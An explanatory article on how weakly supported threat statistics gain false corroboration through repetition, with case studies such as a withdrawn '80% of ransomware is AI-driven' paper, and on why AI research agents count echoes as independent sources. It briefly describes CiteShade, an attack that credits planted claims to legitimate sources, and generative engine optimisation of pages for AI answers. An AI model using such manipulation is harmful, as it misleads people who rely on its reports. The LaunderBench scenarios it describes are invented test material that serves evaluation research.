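# Statistic laundering by AI research agents that compile threat reports

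## What is statistic laundering, and how does a research agent compile a threat report?

Statistic laundering happens when a poorly supported figure comes to look well supported as people repeat and cite it. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminal proceeds pass through enough accounts to look like ordinary income, but a statistic can be laundered without anyone intending it. For example, a security company asks a few hundred customers a loosely worded question, a journalist reports the result, and other websites cite the journalist. Some years later, the percentage appears in a briefing for a government or a board, with several citations but no mention of how many people answered or exactly what the company asked.

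AI now does some of this copying. A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. Security teams have begun to use these agents. A figure's *origin* is the document in which it first appeared, whether it came from a measurement, a survey, an estimate or a guess. An *echo* is a page that repeats the figure without having established it.

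### Threat reports and their sources

A threat report describes attackers, attacks or losses for people who must decide how to defend against them. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes such reports as prose documents about attackers, their methods, and the systems and information they target. Security vendors write them, partly as advertising, and so do government agencies, industry bodies and in-house cyber threat intelligence (CTI) teams.

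Many readers of threat reports control budgets. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025), published by the security training company SANS Institute, surveyed 489 people who work in cyber threat intelligence. Four in five shared their findings in written reports, and 68 per cent of teams produced a "threat landscape" report, an overview of current threats for executives. Executives helped decide what the team should investigate at 52 per cent of organisations, up from 33 per cent a year earlier.

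The material for threat reports comes largely from outside the organisation compiling them. In the same survey, 90 per cent of respondents collected external material, such as news coverage and vendors' feeds, while 64 per cent used data from their own systems. (Of the 489 respondents, 191 worked for cybersecurity service providers, so these percentages are more representative of the cybersecurity industry than of the average company.) A company sees very little beyond the attacks on its own network, and victims elsewhere often don't disclose attacks, so anyone who wants to describe a whole industry or country has to rely on what others have published.

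Even public agencies work this way. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the yearly report of the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers 4,875 incidents that analysts collected mainly from open sources. It acknowledges that espionage campaigns come to light between six months and more than four years late, and that a rise in reports of some threat may reflect the audience's interest more than the attackers' activity. The agency cites primary sources "as much as possible", but many footnotes lead to vendors' blogs and the trade press. For example, the report gives 9,300 "confirmed infections" for ClearFake, a campaign that spread password-stealing software through compromised websites. The footnote leads to a trade news article whose web address mentions 9,300 infected *sites*, but a hurried reader of the report could easily take the number for infected computers.

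The same report's summary also includes the claim that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80 per cent of observed social engineering (attacks that work by deceiving people) worldwide by early 2025. The word "reportedly" indicates that somebody else produced the number. A later writer who drops the word and cites ENISA makes ENISA look like the source of a figure it only repeated.

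Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, describe in *CyberThreat-Eval* how analysts there turn such material into a finished report. A crawler collects articles, so the analysts start from an article about an attack rather than from the attack itself. They reject the irrelevant articles and rank the rest by urgency (triage), then search for further pages about each incident (deep search). As they search, they draft a report around the first article and add to it until new searches bring nothing of substance. One incident takes several hours.

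Several hours per incident is a strong argument for automation. According to the SANS Institute press release *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), 45 per cent of organisations in a survey used AI in their threat intelligence work, mainly to summarise data and write reports. The survey closed in January 2026 and had 401 respondents and several security vendors as sponsors. Microsoft sells an agent that writes threat briefings for chief information security officers (CISOs), managers and analysts. According to Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)*, it does this "in a matter of minutes", while people need hours or days. The agent relies on Microsoft's own threat data and its customers' records of vulnerabilities, whereas a general research agent given the same assignment searches the open web.

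### From question to cited report

The industry calls what such agents do "deep research". The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four parts: planning queries, acquiring information, managing notes, and generating the answer. In *Introducing deep research*, the launch post for its product, OpenAI describes the ability to "cite each claim" as part of what separates a quick summary from a "well-documented, verified answer". Whether a citation verifies a claim depends on what happens before the agent attaches it.

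*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one commercial design in enough detail to trace a statistic through it. Suppose a hospital group asks how common AI-written phishing is and how to respond.

An orchestrator, which is a language model, first breaks the question into tasks. Each task consists of a search query and a short instruction about what to look for, such as "find the share of phishing emails that criminals write with AI". The wording of the query affects the results, because a query for a percentage is likely to bring up pages written to attract people searching for percentages.

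For each task, the system retrieves many documents, and several reader agents process batches of them in parallel. The readers pass on snippets rather than whole pages, and each snippet has a code that identifies its document. If a page gives a percentage in its second paragraph and the sample size in a note at the bottom, the snippet may well contain only the percentage.

An aggregator then merges the snippets for each task into a "mini-report". It is meant to remove duplicates, point out conflicts and discard weak evidence, but it works only from the snippets. The orchestrator compares the mini-reports with its plan and either issues new tasks or calls the writer, another agent, which composes the long report from the mini-reports. Finally, the system converts the identifying codes into a list of references.

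Câmara and colleagues write that those codes allow a reader to trace each claim to its "provenance". Each code is a hash of a web address, a short string computed from it, so it leads back only to the page that the reader agent opened. Provenance in the fuller sense means where a figure came from and who passed it on, which a page's address does not show. If two pages repeat the same survey, their different addresses produce different codes, and the bibliography lists them as two sources.

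The score that Câmara and colleagues used to tune their system also doesn't measure whether sources are independent. They let an automatic procedure rewrite the agents' instructions and kept the versions that scored best on computer science questions. Criteria that experts wrote for each question made up 60 per cent of the score. Another 20 per cent depended on the share of claims with a citation, 10 per cent on the share of citations with a verbatim excerpt, and 10 per cent on whether the answer suited its audience. The best version raised the score from 0.513 to 0.705. An agent can earn full marks for citations and excerpts by quoting pages that merely repeat another source. Similarly, the deep-search test of Chen and colleagues counts a page as useful if it adds information that the first article lacks, even if both go back to the same origin.

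Some systems add a reviewer agent that criticises the draft. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, doubt that this helps much with faults that enter early, because the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer and so checks that the draft is consistent with it. They are also dissatisfied with the standard formats for recording provenance, such as PROV, from the web standards body W3C. A PROV record shows which activities and agents produced a document, but does not link each claim to its evidence.

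### One figure in four documents

Little has to go wrong for a statistic to be laundered, as an invented example shows. Harrow Mail, a company that sells email filters, surveys its customers in March 2023. A figure from the survey then passes through three more documents.

| Document | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Mail's survey, March 2023 | "Of 212 IT managers among our customers, 61% suspect that their company received an AI-written phishing email in the past year." | Nothing |
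| Press article, April 2023 | "61% of companies suspect that they received an AI-written phishing email in the past year, according to a survey from March." | The sample |
| Statistics round-up, "updated for 2026" | "61% of companies suspect that they have received an AI-written phishing email." | The date |
| Research agent's report, 2026 | "61% of companies have suffered AI-driven phishing attacks." | The definition |

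Each writer in the chain did something ordinary. The journalist saved a few words, the compiler of the round-up wanted the list to look current, and the agent condensed a snippet. But the statistic is now about companies in general instead of 212 customers of a firm that sells filters. It also refers to the present instead of a year that ended in early 2023, and to an attack instead of a suspicion about one email.

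Suppose the agent finds and cites both the article and the round-up. The hospital group now sees a claim with two references. This is circular reporting, in which several sources seem to confirm one another but depend on the same origin. If Harrow Mail then quotes the agent's report in a sales brochure as outside support for its survey, the survey will seem to be confirmed by a report that relied on it.

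The example also shows that citation support is different from whether a figure is well founded. Citation support means that the cited page contains the claim the report attributes to it. The agent's sentence lacks citation support because the round-up describes companies that suspected an email, not companies that suffered an attack. If the agent had copied the round-up word for word, citation support would have been perfect, but the figure would have been no better founded. Suppose Harrow Mail then withdraws the survey in 2024, after finding that it counted some customers twice, and nobody corrects the round-up. The 61 per cent becomes a zombie statistic, a figure that keeps circulating after somebody has discredited or disowned it.

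The links behind a laundered figure work, and the number is on the linked page. The model has not invented the figure, though invention is the fault for which language models are best known. Readers can usually detect invention by following the link. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two ENISA reports when links to cited sources did not work, and they found strong signs that an AI had made sources up. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which takes the count from the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

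Laundering also differs from error, because a laundered figure can be correct. The share of companies that suffered such attacks in 2026 may have been 61 per cent, or it may have been higher, but the report gives no good reason to believe the number while appearing to give two. Someone who checks only whether figures are correct will miss a laundered one that happens to be right, and the same process could produce a wrong one next time.

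A related term, "citation laundering", has three meanings in papers from 2026. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses it for a model treating several repetitions of a claim from one weak source as corroboration. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for citing a real and relevant source for a claim stronger than the cited passage supports. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) uses it for an attack that credits a planted claim to a legitimate source. Statistic laundering can involve both false corroboration and overstatement, and it doesn't require an attacker.

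### Copied citations before AI

People were citing works they had not opened long before AI agents existed. The best-known estimate of how common this is comes from Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* (2003), which studied misprints in references. If one author mistypes a page number and dozens of later authors repeat the error, most of them presumably copied the reference from one another.

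Simkin and Roychowdhury's main case was a well-known 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. For a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, they put the chance of repeating someone else's misprint by coincidence at one in 10,000. That is too low, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit of four wrong, but coincidence still falls far short of explaining 78 identical misprints.

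The simplest estimate assumes that whoever made a new misprint had read the paper and whoever repeated an old one had not. With *D* distinct misprints among *T* in total, the share of readers is

*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

This is an upper bound, because a person can also make a fresh typing error while copying. To allow for that, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a small model. Each new author finds the reference in some earlier paper, reads the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies the reference, and in either case adds a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations the model predicts *D* = *NM* distinct misprints and, once the process has settled down, *T* = *NM*/(*R* + *M* − *MR*) misprints altogether. Eliminating *M* gives

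*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) ≈ 0.22.

If the process has not yet stabilised, the answer falls to about 0.17. The headline finding is therefore that only about 20 per cent of people who cite a paper have read it.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate counts as a "reader" anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source, such as a well-kept database, when compiling the reference list. This includes people who looked up the reference without reading any of the paper, and excludes those who read the paper but copied the reference out of laziness, whom the two engineers think are rare. The estimate also extrapolates from 196 careless citers to 4,300 for one very famous paper, although a dozen other papers showed a similar pattern of misprints.

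Second-hand accounts can therefore give 23, 22, 20 or 17 per cent, and the original supports each figure. A worse confusion is possible because a sequel, *Theory of citing* (2011), discusses an earlier study by Broadus in which 23 per cent of the citations were *copied*, and another by Hoerman and Nowicke in which the share was six out of seven, or 86 per cent. The sequel attributes Broadus's low figure to an assumption that all the copying went back to one renowned book, when authors could also have copied from a third source. A writer who sees "23 per cent" without its definition cannot tell whether it is the maximum share of citers who read the paper or the share of citations that were copied.

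## How are inflated threat figures produced, and why do they keep circulating?

In 2025 the claim that AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware attacks spread from a university working paper to the trade press and vendors' blogs within a few months. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment.) Critics publicly rebutted the paper and the university withdrew it, but websites were still repeating the claim in the summer of 2026. Surviving copies of the paper show exactly how the number was produced.

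### The 80 per cent ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) has the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of its four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research consortium at MIT's business school, and two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk. The paper's main finding is narrower than its subtitle. It reports that 80.83 per cent of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". A threat actor is the person or group behind an attack, so the paper classifies groups rather than attacks, and counts every attack by a gang that used a chatbot even once to tidy up an email.

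The paper reports 2,811 recorded incidents and attributes 2,272 of them to AI-using groups. Readers can recalculate both numbers from a table of each gang's attacks about halfway through the paper. The right-hand column below describes the page that Siegel and colleagues cite for each gang.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Page cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory on the gang |
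| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory on the gang |
| Akira | 314 | Web post predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory on the gang |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory on the gang |
| Cactus | 93 | Vendor's blog on how its product detected the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | Vendor's page on a single attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Vendor's analysis of a gang "powered by AI" |
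| **Eight gangs** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | None |
| Medusa | 199 | None |
| **Ten gangs** | **2,811** | |

The "total" is therefore the number of attacks that ten gangs carried out in 2024, and 80.83 per cent is the share carried out by eight of them. The denominator leaves out every other ransomware gang. The security company NCC Group counted 5,263 ransomware attacks in 2024. The eight gangs' share of that count would be 43 per cent, and even that figure would measure how many attacks they carried out, not how much they used AI. The table's heading also describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", which, taken literally, would make the share 100 per cent.

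Siegel and colleagues also make smaller mistakes. They assign the 2,811 incidents to "the 2023-2024 period", but the same table has another 2,751 for 2023. It also attributes 117 attacks in 2023 to RansomHub, although the gang only started in February 2024, according to the advisory that the paper cites on the gang.

Among the sources cited as evidence that the eight gangs used AI, only the one for FunkSec has a title describing a gang already using it, and FunkSec accounts for 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6 per cent. The source for Akira is a forecast for the following year. The paper also cites a Microsoft blog post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub as general support for its roster of 29 AI-using threat actors. The Microsoft post concerns five state-backed hacking groups, none of them among the eight gangs. Siegel and colleagues never explain what a gang had to do to count as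 using AI.

The paper repeated a figure from another source as well as producing its own. It asserts that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000 per cent since 2022 and cites a press release from SlashNext, an email security company. The web address in the footnote refers to a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, a figure that would include emails people wrote themselves.

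### From working paper to headline

Much of the exaggeration happened before any journalist saw the work. The finding about "threat actors utilizing AI" appears in the executive summary as "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The consortium, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, announced in its second-quarter bulletin, *Newsletter #59* (2025), that its researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powers 80 per cent of attacks. In September, MIT Sloan promoted the paper in an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which condenses a report by the technology news site The Register, preserves that title.

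Some news outlets then exaggerated the figure further. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, implies that the remaining fifth of attacks were found to involve no AI. Those attacks were by Play and Medusa, which the paper left out of the 2,272 but still listed among its AI-associated gangs. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, an article for the conference organiser SecureWorld, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from "comprehensive, real-world data". He also changed the count from exactly 2,272 attacks to "more than 2,272".

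One error helps show how the figures were copied, much as misprints did for Simkin and Roychowdhury. Siegel and colleagues accidentally swapped the totals for ALPHV and BlackBasta in a summary table, giving ALPHV 189 attacks instead of 155, though the numbers are correct in the sentence just above the table. Sivesind's article credits ALPHV with 189, so the number came from the table, and evidently nobody checked it against the text. Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* then reproduces Sivesind's article almost word for word, including the assurance about real-world data.

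Other versions of the figure omit the vendor, Safe Security. *The AI Paradox* (2025), from the cloud company Expedient, credits the figure to "a recent MIT Sloan analysis" and applies it to "current" attacks. Without Safe Security's name, a reader has no reason to suspect that a seller of security software was involved in the research. Rosenquist (2025), a security commentator, did link to the paper. That post appeared on a personal blog, Security Boulevard and CISO Platform, so three sites now carry one person's reading of the paper.

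### The objections and the withdrawal

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized the paper on social media in the autumn. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense" and objected that it described nearly every major ransomware gang as using AI without evidence. Beaumont added that the description was also untrue, based on monitoring many of those gangs. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, agreed. Hutchins wrote that the paper's definition of "used AI" amounted to a gang being known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the paper never explained how it established even that.

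Beaumont and Hutchins also mocked the paper for including defunct malware. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered", though both outbreaks happened in 2017, a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model. It also gives Maze, REvil and Conti, gangs that had disbanded before 2023, as examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do. These errors are embarrassing, but none of these names is among the eight gangs behind the 80.83 per cent, so removing them would leave the figure unchanged. The lack of a test for AI use does invalidate the figure. The critics could not prove that no gang used AI, since a criminal can ask a chatbot for help without leaving a trace in the malware, but the burden of proof was on the paper.

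MIT Sloan took the paper down by early November 2025 and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that a new version was coming and restated the main points: criminals are using AI more in ransomware attacks, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's promise of "hard data" and its measurement to two decimal places.

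Some coverage of the withdrawal was also careless. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration, but Beaumont had referred to the company's *technical advisory* board. An advisory board does not govern the company, so the shorter wording makes a real conflict of interest sound larger. Techzine and TechRadar also cited Google's AI search summary as evidence against the 80 per cent figure. Such a summary draws on pages that Google finds, which by then could well have included the critics' own posts.

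MIT Sloan rewrote its promotional article as Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which drops the number but keeps the recommendations. This suggests that the recommendations never depended on the number. In May 2026 the article's editor's note still described the paper as "being updated". The consortium's bulletins for the next three quarters, *Newsletter #61* (2025), *Newsletter #62* (2026) and *Newsletter #63* (2026), announce no revised version. *Newsletter #62* does report a €700,000 grant to CAMS and two partners for a project that will, among other things, try to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, which the 2025 paper needed to do before counting anything.

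Meanwhile, articles repeating the figure stayed online, and it is now a zombie statistic by the definition given earlier. TechRadar's original article had no correction in March 2026, although TechRadar had reported the withdrawal, and Sivesind's had none in July. In June, Çelebi's *MIT Sloan* (2025), an article on the news site Dataconomy, still included the claim that 80 per cent of attacks relied on AI. Dunne's article on the news site Mugglehead still repeated the paper's claims in July, as did Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* in August.

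Similar figures have followed the 80 per cent figure for 2024. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of what victims believe, but victims rarely see how an attacker worked. In October 2026, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked to" could mean that AI ran the attack, or only that somebody in the gang had used it for something, the same ambiguity that discredited the earlier figure. If a writer places 80 per cent for 2024 beside 84 per cent for 2026, the two figures will seem to show a trend.

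### How one survey answer becomes $10 billion

Siegel and colleagues decided that LockBit used AI, and that one decision added 815 attacks to their count. Surveys of losses multiply individual answers in a similar way. The standard account is *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley.

Nobody can ask a whole country what it lost to cybercrime, so a survey asks *n* people, takes the average of their answers and multiplies it by the population *P*:

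estimated total loss = *P* × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

where *x*₁ is the first respondent's reported loss, and so on. Suppose that 1,000 people answer in a country with 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If 999 of them report no loss and one reports losing $50,000, the average is $50, and the estimated national loss is $50 × 200 million = $10 billion. Nobody has checked whether the one respondent lost $50,000, or $5,000, or misunderstood the question.

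The same method works well for voting intentions, because one odd answer in a thousand moves the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. Losses are harder to estimate because a few people can account for most of the total. If one in 10,000 of a country's 200 million adults loses $50,000 each year and nobody else loses anything, the true national loss is $1 billion. A random survey of 1,000 people has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no victims, which gives an estimate of zero, and about a 9 per cent chance of finding exactly one, which gives an estimate of $10 billion. The average over many surveys would be right, but no single survey can come close to $1 billion. A company that paid for the survey is more likely to issue a press release about an estimate of $10 billion than about an estimate of zero.

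Honest mistakes also push the estimate upwards. A respondent who forgets a $500 loss takes $500 off the total, whereas one who types an extra zero on a $5,000 loss adds $45,000. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so understating the same $5,000 loss could not cancel that error. "Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys" compares this to a problem in surveys of sexual behavior. Heterosexual men report more partners on average than women do, although the averages must match in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. A few men with very large claims account for much of the gap.

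Survey refusals can also inflate estimates. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer a survey about cybercrime, a rare kind of loss will look almost five times as common as it is.

Florêncio and Herley found that one or two respondents supplied most of the total in many published estimates. In a 2012 article for *The New York Times*, they cited a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission in which two answers would have added $37 billion to the national estimate, more than all the other answers combined. The commission excluded both and published an estimate of $15.6 billion. That was probably the right decision, but how it treated two people affected the estimate more than everyone else's answers did. Publishers seldom report what an estimate would be without the largest answer, which would help readers see how much it depends on one person.

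Surveys of companies have the same weakness, but with larger sums. *Who Pays?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the costs of cyberattacks as difficult to estimate and gives individual cases, such as the $15 million that the casino operator Caesars paid to hackers in 2023. If a survey of 1,000 firms included one loss of that size, extrapolating to a country with five million firms would add $75 billion to the estimated national total.

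### Trillion-dollar totals

McAfee, the antivirus company, announced in January 2009 that data theft and other cybercrime had cost businesses as much as $1 trillion worldwide. It based the figure on a survey of senior IT managers in several countries, who put their companies' combined losses of intellectual property at $4.6 billion and the cost of repairs at about $600 million. Reaching $1 trillion meant scaling those answers up almost 200-fold. The figure appeared in the press release but not in the research report it advertised. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2012, some of the academics who had worked on the report disowned the number.

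McAfee later sponsored estimates by CSIS, which in 2014 put the annual cost at $375 billion to $575 billion. In 2020 their joint estimate was just over $1 trillion. The methods changed between estimates, so the figures can't safely be read as a trend. A reader who compared only the original figure with the 2020 one might conclude that cybercrime had stayed level for a decade, while a reader who started from the 2014 range might conclude that it had doubled in six years.

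An even larger number now dominates. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, projected in 2020 that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. The company explained that it expected costs to rise by 15 per cent a year from $6 trillion in 2021, and indeed

$6 trillion × 1.15⁴ = $10.5 trillion.

The $6 trillion was itself an earlier projection that started from $3 trillion for 2015. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends entirely on the starting figure and the growth rate. Cybersecurity Ventures describes how it arrived at both but does not publish data that others could use to recalculate them. No measurement made in 2025 confirmed the projection for that year, but writers began to state it in the present tense once the year arrived.

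The definition is also very broad, covering stolen money, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, disruption, investigation, repairs and damage to reputation. Cybersecurity Ventures ranks the total third among national economies, behind the United States and China. But GDP measures what a country produces, while this total measures harm, most of which criminals never receive as income.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Ross Anderson and seven co-authors, separates what criminals earn, what victims lose and what everyone spends on defence for each type of crime. It followed an estimate by the UK government and the defence contractor Detica that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, a figure based largely on guesses about industrial espionage and stolen intellectual property. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned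 its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam, and either number could be called the "cost of spam". Anderson and his colleagues declined to add their estimates into a total because they expected people to quote it without the caveats.

More recent figures with a clearer basis are far smaller, though they measure narrower things. The FBI's complaint centre received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, which understates worldwide losses because many victims never complain and most of those who do are American. Research for the UK government in 2025 put the cost of significant cyberattacks on British businesses at £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5 per cent of GDP. The same share of world output would be somewhat more than $500 billion, or roughly a twentieth of $10.5 trillion. That comparison is itself a crude extrapolation, because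 it treats Britain as typical and leaves out fraud against individuals. Still, no independent measurement comes close to $10.5 trillion, which is nearly a tenth of annual world output, and a loss of that size ought to be visible in national accounts and company results.

### Who benefits from a large number

A frightening statistic is cheap advertising for a security vendor. The ransomware paper recommends AI-driven "risk quantification", with a footnote to a blog post about Safe Security's own product. The university also gained from the claim, because CAMS attracts companies as members and a striking result gives them a reason to join. No one in the chain had to be dishonest, because each had a reason to prefer "80% of attacks" to "eight gangs, about which little is known".

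Journalists on a deadline receive a finished story with a number and a respected name, and checking the table behind the number would take longer than writing the article. Statistics round-up pages list dozens of such numbers under a title promising the latest figures, and they attract search traffic and links from other writers who need a number. Compilers have little reason to remove an entry, because a correction brings in no visitors. The claim that 60 per cent of small businesses close after a cyberattack lasted for years on such pages.

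AI search may give publishers another reason to include statistics. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari et al., 2024) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for editing web pages so that AI search tools use more of them. The researchers' test system took the top five Google results for a question and had a language model write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much of the new answer cited it, giving more weight to words near the top. Adding statistics, quotations or references raised a page's share by roughly 30 to 40 per cent compared with the unedited version. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old tactic for ordinary search engines, did little or nothing. The score did not measure whether the added statistics were true.

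This is weaker evidence than marketing agencies make of it. The rewritten page was already among the five given to the model, so the experiment shows how a page can gain space in an answer, not how it gets found. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) later tested such edits on a wider range of tasks and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page nearer to the front of the material given to the model helped much more, and any benefit from the edits shrank as more competitors adopted them. Publishers who believe the earlier result will still add statistics to their pages, so the web will fill up with them whether or not the edits work.

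Press coverage may do more than any edit to get a vendor's number into AI-written answers. Mahe Chen, Nick Koudas and colleagues at the University of Toronto found in 2025 that AI search tools strongly favoured independent publications over companies' own websites. If so, a vendor has a reason to get news sites to repeat its number, for example by issuing a press release.

### The case for vendor data

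It would be easy to conclude from all this that threat reports should ignore vendors. They can't afford to. A company whose software runs on millions of computers sees attacks that no university or statistics office will ever observe. In December 2020 it was the security company FireEye, investigating a break-in on its own network, that uncovered the Russian espionage campaign which had spread through SolarWinds software and reached several US government departments. The government had not noticed. AI developers are in a similar position with regard to misuse of their models, because only they hold the records of what users asked for. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign, outsiders complained, with some justice, that the company had published too little for them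 to check. But had Anthropic published nothing, nobody else could have. (That percentage is a share of the work within one campaign, and it could easily merge with the 80 per cent of ransomware attacks.)

Vendors also publish findings that don't help their sales. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reported that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Researchers at Microsoft, a large seller of security products, wrote the classic critique of cybercrime surveys.

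Dismissing every vendor's claim is also a mistake. Beaumont and Hutchins were right about the 2025 paper, but a reader who concluded from the affair that AI-run ransomware is a marketing invention would now be badly informed. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, describes a campaign in which the 3AM ransomware group used AI to automate attacks, with schools among the victims. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research from around the Black Hat security conference in August found AI making attacks faster and more numerous, using methods defenders already knew. The 80.83 per cent figure is still a bad measurement of 2024, regardless of these later developments.

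A vendor's count of what it saw is generally more trustworthy than its claim about the world. A company can report how many attacks it blocked on its customers, although that number depends on who buys the product and what the product can detect. To say what share of all attacks uses AI, the company needs a definition of AI use and a denominator, and it may have neither. The same test applies to universities. MIT's name made the ransomware figure more persuasive but did not improve the denominator, and anyone could have found the fault by adding up ten numbers in a table.

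## Why do agents take repetition for independent confirmation?

How much a repeated claim should count depends on whether the people repeating it had any evidence of their own. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Suppose that, before reading anything, an analyst puts the odds that most companies received an AI-written phishing email last year at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Each report then multiplies the odds:

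final odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Here *L*₁ is how many times more likely the first report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. *L*₂ is the same ratio for the second report, given that the first exists, and so on.

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 4. One report that triples the odds raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Five independent reports of the same quality multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which gives 243 to 4, or about 98 per cent. But if all five pages repeat one survey, only the first triples the odds. The writers of the other four would have repeated the survey whether or not it was right, so their pages leave the odds at 3 to 4. An agent that treats the five pages as independent will be about 98 per cent sure of a claim that, on the evidence, is more likely false than true.

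Real cases often fall between these two. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs overlapping evidence about consciousness in AI, adds that two different papers relying on the same wire report would give the man more support than two copies of one paper, but less than two separate investigations. They give more support than two copies because one of the editors might have checked the story before printing it.

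Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such partly dependent reports should count. Suppose three reports from the same source agree, and each is right 65 per cent of the time. They count as three reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies.

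Ignoring the dependence between reports can make estimates less reliable. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compared two ways of pooling 16 reports that all went back to one origin. The method that assumed independence gave ranges that contained the true value 40 per cent of the time, while the method that allowed for the shared origin did so 86 per cent of the time. The gap closed when each report had its own origin.

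Echoes are also common in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 per cent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the links they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share must be higher, because many articles' near-copies were outside the sample and the software could only match similar text. When three language models reworded 200 articles each, the software linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

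### Five pages about an invented bronze

LaunderBench, which Jiao and colleagues released in November 2026, tests whether language models notice when several pages share one weak origin. It covers the last step of a research agent's work, writing an answer from pages already retrieved.

In one example, a user asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze and how well established the figure is. The model sees five pages, each with its web address and a note of the pages it cites. Four, including an encyclopedia and a trade news site, state 924 °C as fact, and each cites only the fifth. The fifth is the blog of a hobbyist who melts scrap in a garage furnace, never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the number a hunch. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered that the figure was well established because "it is widely documented across multiple sources".

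Jiao and colleagues used invented subjects, such as Karneth bronze, so that a model could not answer from memory. For the main test, Anthropic's Claude Opus drafted 100 scenarios in 20 fields, from town histories to the rules of games, and a program set the citation links. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked that it had no information about the subject, that the origin was weak and that every page led back to that origin. These checks and some automatic ones rejected about 40 per cent of first drafts.

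The links follow three patterns. In a linear chain, each page cites another until the chain reaches the origin. In a star, every page cites the origin directly. In what Jiao and colleagues call fake corroboration, two chains look separate but end at the same page. The star was generally the least convincing pattern. GPT-4.1 accepted 7 of 33 claims in stars, 22 of 33 with fake corroboration, and 33 of 34 in linear chains.

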